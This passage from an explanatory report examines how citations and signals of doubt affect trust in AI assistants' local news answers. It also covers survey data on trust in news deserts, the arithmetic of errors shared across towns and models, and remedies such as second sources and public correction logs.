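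An answer with a bad link can also be correct, and most of these answers were sound, except those about inflation and vaccines. Google's summary of how governments fight inflation included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article with "Deflation" in its title. The vaccine summary gave a much narrower age range for a booster than the article it cited. Links raised trust in the inflation answer but had no detectable effect on trust in the vaccine answer. Two answers are too few to show how people would react to a wrong answer about water rates with a council link beneath it.

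The links had a larger effect on people without a college degree. Since far fewer adults in news deserts have degrees, links might have a somewhat larger effect there, though it would probably still be small.

Admitting doubt had a larger effect than citing sources. Another group saw coloured highlighting that showed how well Google could support particular statements, and their trust was 0.16 points lower on average. Within that group, trust was 0.34 points lower when the highlighting marked only doubtful statements than when it also marked well-supported ones. An assistant's maker could therefore expect users to trust it less if it marked the 15% water-rate rise as unconfirmed, even though doing so would make it more worthy of trust.

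Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 participants each ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice in March 2024 and rate their trust in every answer out of ten. Trust averaged 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one citation and 8.17 for answers with five. Adding one citation raised trust, but increasing the number from one to five had no detectable further effect.

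The researchers gave some participants irrelevant citations, taken at random from other people's questions. After adjustment for age, education and other factors, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones raised it by 0.27 points less. That leaves an increase of only about 0.13 points for random citations, which by a rough calculation a study of this size can't distinguish from zero. Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that even random citations increase trust.

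People reacted when every citation was irrelevant, but in Li and Aral's study, one bad link among the citations made no measurable difference. Perhaps a single bad link is easy to overlook.

### What happens when people check

Participants in the ChatGPT experiment could see a citation's web address by moving the mouse over its number, and the researchers counted this as checking. People checked 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, just under 10%. They were more likely to check an answer with five citations than an answer with one. City dwellers also checked more often, but only 35 participants lived in rural areas, so this is weak evidence about most news deserts.

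People gave lower trust ratings to answers they checked. Checking may have exposed bad citations, or people may have checked because they already doubted the answer. Ding and colleagues had expected doubt to lead to checking, on the theory that we monitor what we don't trust, but their experiment can't separate the two explanations because participants chose whether to check. When people checked answers with random citations, their trust ratings averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citations.

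Seeing an irrelevant address did not detectably lower people's trust in the chatbot's next few answers, but there were too few checks to rule out a modest drop. If the result is right, a resident who catches an assistant citing the wrong county may still believe what it says about the school board soon afterward.

In the water-rates example, as with the vaccine answer, the link leads to a real page on the right subject, but the page doesn't support the claim. A reader who checked only the web address would see the council's site and probably feel reassured.

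### Whether the name matters

Neither experiment varied the reputation of the organisations behind the links, so neither can show how much a trusted newspaper's name adds. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in Britain that asked about this. More than 90% of people who completely trusted a cited source trusted the AI answer, compared with about 25% of those who felt neutral about the source and about 10% of those who completely distrusted it.

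These differences are far larger than the 0.09 points in Li and Aral's experiment, and a newspaper's name probably doesn't explain all of them. Some people are more trusting than others and will rate both the source and the answer highly. The survey was also conducted for a trade body of online publishers, which wants AI companies to pay for its members' work. To measure the effect of a name, researchers would have to show people the same answer and randomly vary the outlet it cites.

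Interviews make it plausible that a source's name affects whether people trust an assistant's answer. Participants in *When Should I Trust This* (2026), a study of how chatbots could show that an answer is reliable, judged sources by reputation and past experience. Some thought one credible source was enough, while another wanted "three different places, three different sources". For many questions about a small county, even a correct answer would not have three different sources.

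Some readers trust a newspaper's name more than others do. In the Media Insight Project's survey, 25% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans had a great deal of confidence in local news, with no such gap for chatbots. In Li and Aral's experiment, links also raised Democrats' trust more than Republicans', as one would expect if links carry over trust in the media, though not all of the links led to news sites. Trust in a local paper can also fall quickly. *The Fragility of the Local News Trust Advantage* (Archer and Peterson, 2025) reports a survey experiment in which reading a Republican politician's attack on a local newspaper sharply reduced trust in it.

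Other recent experiments have tested labels on material other than local news. *Label Over Logic* (2026) covers online comments, some of them containing faulty arguments. Among the 415 participants who correctly identified the label they had seen, average trust was 3.69 for comments labelled as human, 2.88 for those labelled as AI and 2.71 for those with no label. Compared with no label, the human label raised trust considerably, while the AI label did not detectably lower it. A reporter's byline may similarly raise trust in a story about the council.

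Trust can also pass from AI to the news. Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025), in *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception*, showed 1,000 people political news with credibility scores from an AI, which influenced their judgement more than likes and shares did. A third of people who use chatbots for news already ask them whether a source is reliable. In a town with no reporter to contradict it, an assistant's assessment of a Facebook rumour could strongly influence what residents believe.

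### Who gets the blame for an error

People may partly blame a newspaper when an AI answer that carries its name is wrong. In a survey of 2,000 British adults that the BBC published in 2025, 36% thought AI companies should ensure that answers are accurate, and 31% wanted the government or regulators to set and enforce rules (Ponsford, 2025, *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*). Another 23% thought news providers should be responsible for material associated with their name, even if an AI summary had introduced the error.

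The survey also measured people's instinctive reaction, and 35% agreed that the news source should be responsible for errors in AI-generated news. The 12-point difference suggests that many people haven't thought much about the question. The survey measured opinions about responsibility, and people who hold a newspaper partly responsible for an error won't necessarily stop reading it. The BBC argues that errors damage confidence in the outlets named, which is plausible, though as a publisher it has an interest in saying so.

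A small weekly would have more trouble than the BBC defending itself against errors attributed to it. If it reported a 9% rise and an assistant cited it for a figure of 15%, the editor might learn of the mistake only from an angry subscriber. Assistants seldom name the paper, though, so most of their answers, right or wrong, won't affect its reputation. In a town with no paper, the assistant's link leads to the council, and residents may blame the clerk for a figure that was accurate when the agenda came out.

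People seem to value human checks. In Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, a study for the BBC, 43% of British adults were more likely to trust the use of AI in news if somebody had checked the facts. This favours arrangements like the Midcoast Villager's, where a reporter reads the meeting summary before using it, over assistants that answer each resident privately.

### Why users trust chatbots more

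Only 20% of people in the Digital News Report 2026 trusted news from AI chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted most news most of the time. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who used chatbots for news and 17% among everyone else, but this difference doesn't show that using a chatbot makes people trust it. About 100 in every 1,000 people use chatbots for news each week, so those who trust chatbot news would include roughly 44 users and 150 non-users.

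| | Trust news from chatbots | Don't say they trust it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 users | 44 | 56 |
| 900 non-users | 153 | 747 |

Users are more than twice as likely as non-users to trust chatbots, and people who trust chatbots are about three times as likely as others to use them (44 of 197, compared with 56 of 803). Experience may have built the trust, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start and keep using them, which is called selection. If selection explains most of the gap, sceptical residents who turn to ChatGPT after their paper closes will stay sceptical, and trust among users will fall as more of them start using it.

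The count also shows that stated trust and reliance can differ widely. More than half of the people who get news from chatbots don't say they trust it, though some of them may be neutral. More than three-quarters of the people who trust chatbots don't use them for news.

Comparing countries doesn't settle the question either. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reproduces a chart in which differences in trust account for about 80% of the variation in use between countries, with Nigeria and Kenya high on both and Britain and the United States low. Trust and use could each cause the other, or both could depend on something else, such as how much people trust the alternatives. Similarly, RTDNA (2025), an association of American broadcast journalists, found that people who follow local news less than daily are more likely to question whether they can trust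 it.

The Media Insight Project asked Americans aged 13 and over how much confidence they had in four kinds of source.

| Source | A great deal of confidence, everyone | A great deal, users only | Hardly any, users only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local news | 17% | 20% | 20% |
| National news | 14% | 17% | 28% |
| Independent creators | 7% | 9% | 34% |
| AI chatbots | 5% | 10% | 41% |

The American Press Institute's summary of the results, *While average confidence in news sources remains low*, describes users' confidence in chatbots and in local news as "close together". That is fair for the shares with a great deal of confidence, but twice as many users have hardly any confidence in chatbots as in local news. Some of the people counted as chatbot users may not be, since the survey seems to have included everyone who gave a rating, even adults who had said they never got news from chatbots.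 Actual users are probably somewhat more confident in chatbots than the table suggests.

When people had to choose the one best source of useful information, 41% picked local news and 10% picked chatbots. At least nationally, Americans haven't transferred much of their stated trust to assistants so far.

### Trust inside news deserts

Medill's 2025 survey of 1,000 people found that 46% of news-desert residents trusted local news, compared with 59% of residents in well-served counties, according to Media Confidential's *News Deserts Turning To Alternatives For Local News* (2026). With about 500 people in each group, chance alone is unlikely to produce a 13-point gap.

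The missing newspapers may explain the lower trust. Only 9% of desert residents had spoken to a journalist in the previous five years, compared with 22% elsewhere, and people more easily trust a reporter they have met. But the survey took place only once, so the lower trust may have come first and helped to drive the papers out of business. The two groups of counties also differ in income and education. Respondents may have understood the question differently too, since someone in a desert who rates "local news" may be thinking of a television station 80 miles away.

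The 46% is consistent with two opposite guesses about assistants. People who have lost confidence in local news may be readier to try something else, or they may distrust anything that claims to tell them the news. None of these surveys compares trust in assistants inside and outside news deserts, and none of the experiments tests whether residents shift their trust to assistants after a newspaper closes. The three explanations make different predictions about whether they would.

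| Why residents depend on an assistant | Stated trust in it after a closure | Reliance on it after a closure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It cites a newspaper they trust | Falls as the paper's stories go out of date | Falls or stays the same |
| It is useful for other things | Unaffected by the closure | Unaffected by the closure |
| They have nothing else | Stays the same | Rises |

To test these predictions, researchers would have to survey residents before and after their newspaper closed and compare them with residents of similar towns that kept their papers, as Gao and colleagues did with bond yields. They would need to ask separately whether people trust an assistant and what they last did because of its answer. The first interviews would have to take place before anyone knew which papers would close. With 170 closures in little more than a year, a survey of several hundred towns with struggling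 papers would probably include enough closures.

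## Whether a few assistants would make many towns wrong at once

If residents come to rely on assistants after their papers close, people in hundreds of counties will get answers from the same few companies. The errors in those answers may be correlated, meaning that when one source is wrong, another is more likely to be wrong too.

Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors. It bunches them together, and some simple arithmetic shows by how much.

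### The arithmetic for 238 counties

If each of the 238 news deserts in Medill's latest count were one town, someone in each might ask an assistant a local question on the same day. If each answer had a 5% chance of being wrong, which is roughly the best result in the tests of voting information before the midterms, the expected number of misinformed towns would be 238 × 0.05, or 11.9. That average is the same no matter how strongly the errors are correlated.

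The spread around the average depends on r, the correlation between errors in different towns. It is 0 if an error in one town makes errors elsewhere no more or less likely, and 1 if the towns are always all right or all wrong. Each town contributes p(1 − p) to the variance of the total, plus rp(1 − p) for each of the other N − 1 towns. The variance is therefore Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical departure from the average.

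| Correlation | Expected number of misinformed towns | Standard deviation | What this could look like |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.9 | 3.4 | Nearly always between 5 and 19 towns |
| 0.2 | 11.9 | 23.4 | Six or seven towns on most days, about 113 on one day in twenty |
| 1 | 11.9 | 51.9 | No towns on most days, all 238 on one day in twenty |

The pattern in the middle row arises if each town has a 45% chance of depending on one shared answer and otherwise depends on an answer of its own. On most days the shared answer is right, and the few errors are unrelated. When the shared answer is wrong, nearly half the towns are wrong with it. Other mechanisms could produce the same correlation with fewer or more towns wrong on the worst days, so that number can't be worked out from r alone.

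Errors that affect many towns at once do more harm than scattered errors only on some questions. If an assistant gives the wrong bin collection day, each household suffers about equally whether the mistake affects one town or a hundred. But if it gives the wrong deadline for postal ballots, many lost votes in one state in one year could change a result, while the same number spread over several states and elections probably wouldn't.

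### What could mislead different towns together

People in these towns ask about different facts. The false story about a drowning in Gallup could mislead people who asked about Gallup, but it didn't affect what an assistant would say about a flood in Illinois. Errors in different towns would be correlated only if they had a common cause.

| Common cause | How it could mislead several towns | Which towns would escape |
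| --- | --- | --- |
| A model update | The assistant starts to report agenda items as decisions | Those whose councils passed the proposal unchanged |
| A search index | Small local sites drop out of the results | Those that had no such site |
| A habit of deferring to officials | The assistant repeats a police or council account as fact | Those where the account was right |
| A licensing deal | The assistant gains or loses access to a chain's papers | Those that the chain doesn't cover |
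| An outage | Nobody gets an answer | None, but people can see that something has failed |

A model update could produce correlated errors even if the towns had no facts in common. For example, if councils change one proposal in five before passing it, an assistant that reports agenda items as decisions will be wrong in a fifth of the towns. If the assistant does this in one month out of four and otherwise makes no mistakes, its average error rate is again 5%. It misleads about 48 towns in a bad month and none in the other months, which gives a correlation of about 0.16 and a standard deviation of 21 towns.

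Even in a bad month, the other 190 towns get a correct answer, because their councils passed what was on the agenda. If the fault became permanent, about 48 towns would be wrong every month, give or take six. The errors would no longer be correlated in the sense the formula measures, but the assistant would have a steady error rate of 20%, which is worse. A high correlation across towns therefore requires faults that come and go.

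An assistant can change suddenly for all its users. ChatGPT did when it began to cite major publishers far less, though Crowe's figures for that drop don't show that its answers got worse. News deserts may be less exposed to some of these causes than other places, because a county with no local news site can't lose one from the search index, although it could lose a regional paper that sometimes covers it.

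In the clearest shared error in the tests so far, five of six models gave De la Fuente and colleagues the same outdated Arizona deadline. The rule is the same in every Arizona county, so the wrong answer could have reached voters in all of them. Towns in one state share many such facts about benefits, school funding and elections. But official pages and several newspapers also explain state rules, so an assistant is more likely to get them right than to find out what one council did on Tuesday.

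### One newspaper, many newspapers

Residents of a town with one newspaper already tended to share the same errors. If the weekly printed 15% instead of 9%, everyone who relied on it had the wrong water rate. Assistants might make shared errors less common within a town, because neighbours use different products and word their questions differently.

If they all use the same assistant, though, the reduction may be small. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a test in which ten copies of one model answered forecasting questions. Their errors were so alike that the ten together were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. As a group they got 67.6% of the questions right, slightly less than one copy alone.

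Everybody could at least see the newspaper's mistake. The town clerk and the councillors read the same page, and any of them could ring the editor. A correction in the next issue would reach many of the people who had read the error. An assistant gives its wrong answer to one person at a time, so the clerk may never learn of it.

Long before ChatGPT, newspaper chains and wire services supplied the same material to many papers, so a mistake in a wire story about the state budget could appear in dozens of towns the next morning. But a wire service can send a correction to every paper that took the story, and each editor then knows which readers to tell.

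This shared material was mostly about the state, the nation or sport. The council report usually came from somebody who worked in the town, so a mistake in it reached only that town's readers. With assistants, towns share a source for council news too. Newspaper chains had begun to link towns' council coverage by cutting staff. McClatchy's layoffs left several cities short of council news at once, although they didn't give readers in each city the same false statement.

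A few assistants could well make towns more likely to be wrong at the same time than if each town had a good weekly newspaper. The comparison with what these counties have now is harder to judge, because their residents already rely heavily on Facebook groups and television, and one regional station may serve many counties.

### What a second assistant's agreement proves

A resident who doubts ChatGPT's answer can put the same question to Gemini. How much that helps depends on r, the correlation between the two assistants' errors. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both are wrong is p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)] (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026, *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*). For two assistants that are each wrong 10% of the time, that chance is 1% if their errors are uncorrelated and 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09) if r is 0.5.

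The table shows what follows for a question with a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the council passed the increase.

| | Unrelated errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 81% | 85.5% |
| One right, one wrong | 18% | 9% |
| Both wrong | 1% | 5.5% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 1.2% | 6.0% |

A resident who asked only one assistant a yes-or-no question would have a 10% chance of a wrong answer. If a second assistant agrees, the chance falls to 1.2% when their errors are unrelated, but only to 6% when the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.5. Asking a second assistant still helps in that case, but its agreement is much weaker evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence on a question with many possible answers, such as the new water rate, because two assistants that are both wrong may give different figures.

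### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that were both wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. They used existing results from 71 models on 14,042 exam questions, each with three wrong options. Such pairs matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. In a second set, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for guessing.

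Models from the same company matched more often, but only by two to seven percentage points after controlling for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even across companies. If this continues, better assistants will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of them will be mistakes that a second assistant also makes.

The questions came from exams, and the models answered them without searching the web. Some wrong options are also more tempting than others, so two people who didn't know the answer might well pick the same one. We should therefore expect a match rate above 33% even from unrelated models.

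A later study, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), measured the correlation itself. Nine models from seven companies judged how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether one follows from the other. On the first 1,000 questions, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If r is that average, n models are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent votes, which is 2.2 for these nine. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, while fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were unrelated.

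The divisor is the expression in square brackets in the formula for towns. By that rule, 238 towns with a correlation of 0.2 vary about as much as five independent towns would. Human judges in Kohli's test weren't fully independent either, though they scored 5.8, well above the models. That comparison favours people, because the answer counted as right was whichever one most of 100 human judges had chosen.

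Forecasting gives a higher figure, but that figure overstates how similar the models' judgments are. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But an error here is the gap between the forecast and what happened, so errors correlate partly because every forecast is measured against the same outcome. Two forecasters who said 60% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

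Shared errors in models mislead a town only if people act on them. Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch. The human forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than one would expect from people learning what was going to happen. The test was too small to rule out a modest influence, and skilled forecasters are probably less likely than most people to copy a chatbot.

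Correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all the models fail at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 competition maths problems. Every model got the same 17 problems wrong, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% that the pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 cases, the true rate could be from 3% to 8%. The result is still a real example of the problem with the middle row of the towns table, where a single correlation doesn't determine how many towns are wrong on the worst day.

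### Whether the models are alike or the questions are hard

Two unrelated assistants will both do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, and this alone makes their errors correlated. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the exam results that Kim and colleagues, including Garg, had used, allowing for how hard each question was. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

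The reanalysis doesn't prove that the models are independent, because it estimated each question's difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the method will label that subject as hard and the results won't show the blind spot. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by starting with only OpenAI's models, which showed almost no excess correlation. As they added models from other companies, excess correlation appeared among the OpenAI models. They conclude that they can't tell which explanation is right for these exams.

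If the only document online is the agenda, any assistant will struggle to answer a question about the water rates, and a second one may well make the same mistake as the first. Their agreement is poor evidence that the answer is right, whether the models share a blind spot or just have the same page to read. The remedy depends on the cause. More variety among models would help with a shared blind spot, but if nobody has published the answer, a reporter needs to cover the story or the clerk needs to post records sooner.

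*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the wording and meaning of different models' replies to open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Answers from different models had average similarity scores of 71% to 82%. The study is sometimes cited as evidence of shared error, but the scores don't directly measure factual mistakes, because no answer to such a request is wrong. Similar answers to a factual question, such as one about a water rate, may also simply be correct.

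The result is in dispute even as a measure of sameness. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of replies expressing quite different ideas still scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Much of the similarity comes from answering the same request, but that doesn't explain all of it, since the original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often. Models do favour certain ideas. About 80% of the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected compared time to a river. Neither study had people answer the same requests, so we don't know whether their answers would have been much more varied.

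### Different scores, different sources

Assistants differ on local questions. In Liu and colleagues' test on government rules, the best and worst models were 38 percentage points apart on local questions and 26 points apart on federal ones. The chatbots in the BBC-based study by Suzgun and colleagues drew on noticeably different news sites. Both findings count against the idea that all assistants are effectively a single source.

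A difference in accuracy between assistants doesn't prove that their errors are independent. If one assistant gets 10 of 100 local questions wrong and another gets 30 wrong, the second could still have missed all 10 that the first missed.

| | Unrelated errors | All the first one's errors are also errors of the second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right | 63 | 70 |
| Only the first wrong | 7 | 0 |
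| Only the second wrong | 27 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 10 |

The two assistants score 90% and 70% in both columns. In the first, someone who checks the better assistant's answers against the other's could catch seven of its ten mistakes. In the second, the other assistant is wrong whenever the better one is, so checking can reveal a mistake only when their wrong answers differ. Researchers can't tell from accuracy scores alone which column is closer to the truth. They have to count how often both assistants get the same question wrong.

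When assistants cite different sources, their answers are more likely to be independent, but two sites may have copied the same police statement. The chatbots that made similar mistakes in Hindi had cited different sites, and Suzgun and colleagues suspect that search systems share a weakness in handling the language. In the test by Liu and colleagues, every model used the same search tool, so a council page missing from its index would have been missing for all of them. Real products don't all use the same search system, so their errors should be less alike than in that test.

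Models may share fewer mistakes when they work from a text they are given. *From Outliers to Errors* (2026) examined four models' translations of Buddhist scriptures written in Pali, an ancient Indian language. Of 150 passages with a major error, 132 had one in only one model's translation, and none had one in all four. This is encouraging for questions that an assistant can answer from posted meeting minutes. But the researchers checked only translations that differed unusually widely from reference versions, so they could have missed some shared errors in other models' translations of the same passages.

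None of these studies measured shared error on questions about small towns, so the correlations of 0.39 and 0.5 only illustrate what is possible. The real figure probably varies a lot with the question. It should be low when the minutes are online and one assistant misreads them, and high when every assistant has only the agenda.

### What the theory of monoculture predicts

The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's whole crop if every field has the same variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proved a more surprising result, which doesn't depend on an outside shock such as disease. In its model, two firms take turns hiring one person each from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both can buy.

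Under the conditions of the theorem, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. The firm that hires second must then take the next name on the list its rival has just used. It would otherwise have made its own ranking, and when two rankings disagree about who is best, the top name on the new one is on average better than the second name on the old one. When the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than the firms' own rankings, losing the second ranking outweighs the gain in accuracy, and the two firms together hire worse people than if neither had used the algorithm.

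This doesn't apply directly to local news, because the firms are competing for the same candidates, while a correct answer about one town's water rates doesn't harm any other town. If an assistant is more accurate than whatever residents used before, the expected number of misinformed towns falls, even if the remaining errors affect many towns at once.

The theorem's point about second looks is more relevant where people combine what they know. When voters in many counties choose one governor, their separate mistakes about a candidate's record partly cancel out, but a mistake they all got from the same assistant would not.

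Later theoretical work finds less cause for concern. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), Hedden and Raghavan review the main objections, mostly using hiring as the example, and conclude that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They reject the common complaint that one shared algorithm must shut more people out of work, because the number of jobs doesn't change. They accept that several independent algorithms provide better information than one of similar accuracy, although a single system that combined them could do as well if one could be built. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) models hiring and also finds no grave risk to overall welfare.

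Raghavan co-wrote both the original theorem and this defence. One point in the defence is that a fault in a single shared system may be easier to find and remove than many separate faults, and this applies well to assistants.

### A second assistant, another source or a public log

If two assistants each get 10% of questions wrong and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second would be right on 45% of the questions that the first gets wrong, compared with 90% if their errors were unrelated. Choosing the second assistant from another company may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of models on simple true-or-false claims, using two methods that read a judgement from a model's internal activity. With one method, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to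 8.9%. With the other method, that share rose slightly. The share depended on each model's accuracy as well as on how different the two models were.

Companies could combine models that differ more from one another. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by checking how well their replies compress together as computer files. Groups of five chosen for their differences gave about a tenth fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable groups. This is useful to a developer, but a resident is unlikely to consult five assistants about a parking permit. Chen found that combinations of models rarely beat the best single one, which suggests that most people would do better to pick the most accurate assistant for the task.

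Even a confident second answer can be wrong. In a small comparison of GPT-4.1 with three Claude models, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that all four got six of 46 science questions wrong, and that models from both companies were highly confident in the wrong answers they shared.

Gorbett and colleagues also used a check that doesn't require knowing the truth. They gave each model a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. In models' written answers, this exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models had accepted. A resident could try something similar by asking in separate conversations whether the council passed the 15% increase and whether it passed a smaller one. If the assistant says yes to both, the resident knows to phone the clerk. But an assistant that has misread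 the agenda as a decision will probably give the same wrong account both times, so the check would miss the error.

A source with different information helps more than a second assistant, even if it is less accurate. Suppose a weekly paper gets yes-or-no facts wrong 20% of the time, twice as often as an assistant, but its errors are unrelated to the assistant's because its reporter attended the meeting. When the paper and the assistant agree, the chance that both are wrong is 2.7%. For two assistants with a correlation of 0.5 it was 6%, although each is more accurate than the paper. A recording of the meeting or a call to somebody who attended could serve the same purpose. A paper that only rewrites the council's press release could not, because it would repeat the council's mistakes.

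This only works where another source exists, so it is least useful in the counties that most need it. An assistant can help a little by naming its source. A resident who sees that ChatGPT and Gemini both relied on the same agenda will know they have only one piece of evidence.

The third remedy would be for AI companies to publish their corrections, as newspapers do. A public log could list the kind of question, what the assistant got wrong, the places affected and the date of the repair, without revealing anybody's conversation. It would be most useful for faults that mislead many towns, because one report could lead to a repair for all of them. If a fault affects 48 towns and there is a 2% chance in each that somebody notices and reports it, the chance of at least one report is 62%, compared with 2% for a fault that affects only one town.

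Most reports of errors would probably come from places that still have newspapers. An assistant that mistakes agendas for decisions will do so in those places too, and a reporter who watched the council cut a proposed increase from 15% to 9% will recognise 15% as wrong. Fixing the assistant would then also correct the mistake in counties where nobody was in a position to notice it.

The company would decide what to include in a log and would have reason to leave out embarrassing failures, unless an outside body could add entries. Few residents would read the log, and it would not help anyone who had already missed a deadline. The company could also alert the users who received the wrong answer, if it keeps their conversations and can identify the faulty ones.

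A log would also do little about errors that come from missing information. Waldman points out that AI companies may be able to fix an assistant that names the wrong Pope by changing their code, but that a shortage of local reporting is a different problem. A company could teach its assistant not to treat agendas as decisions. The assistant would then tell the resident that it couldn't find the result of Tuesday's vote, but the resident would still need somebody to report that result.
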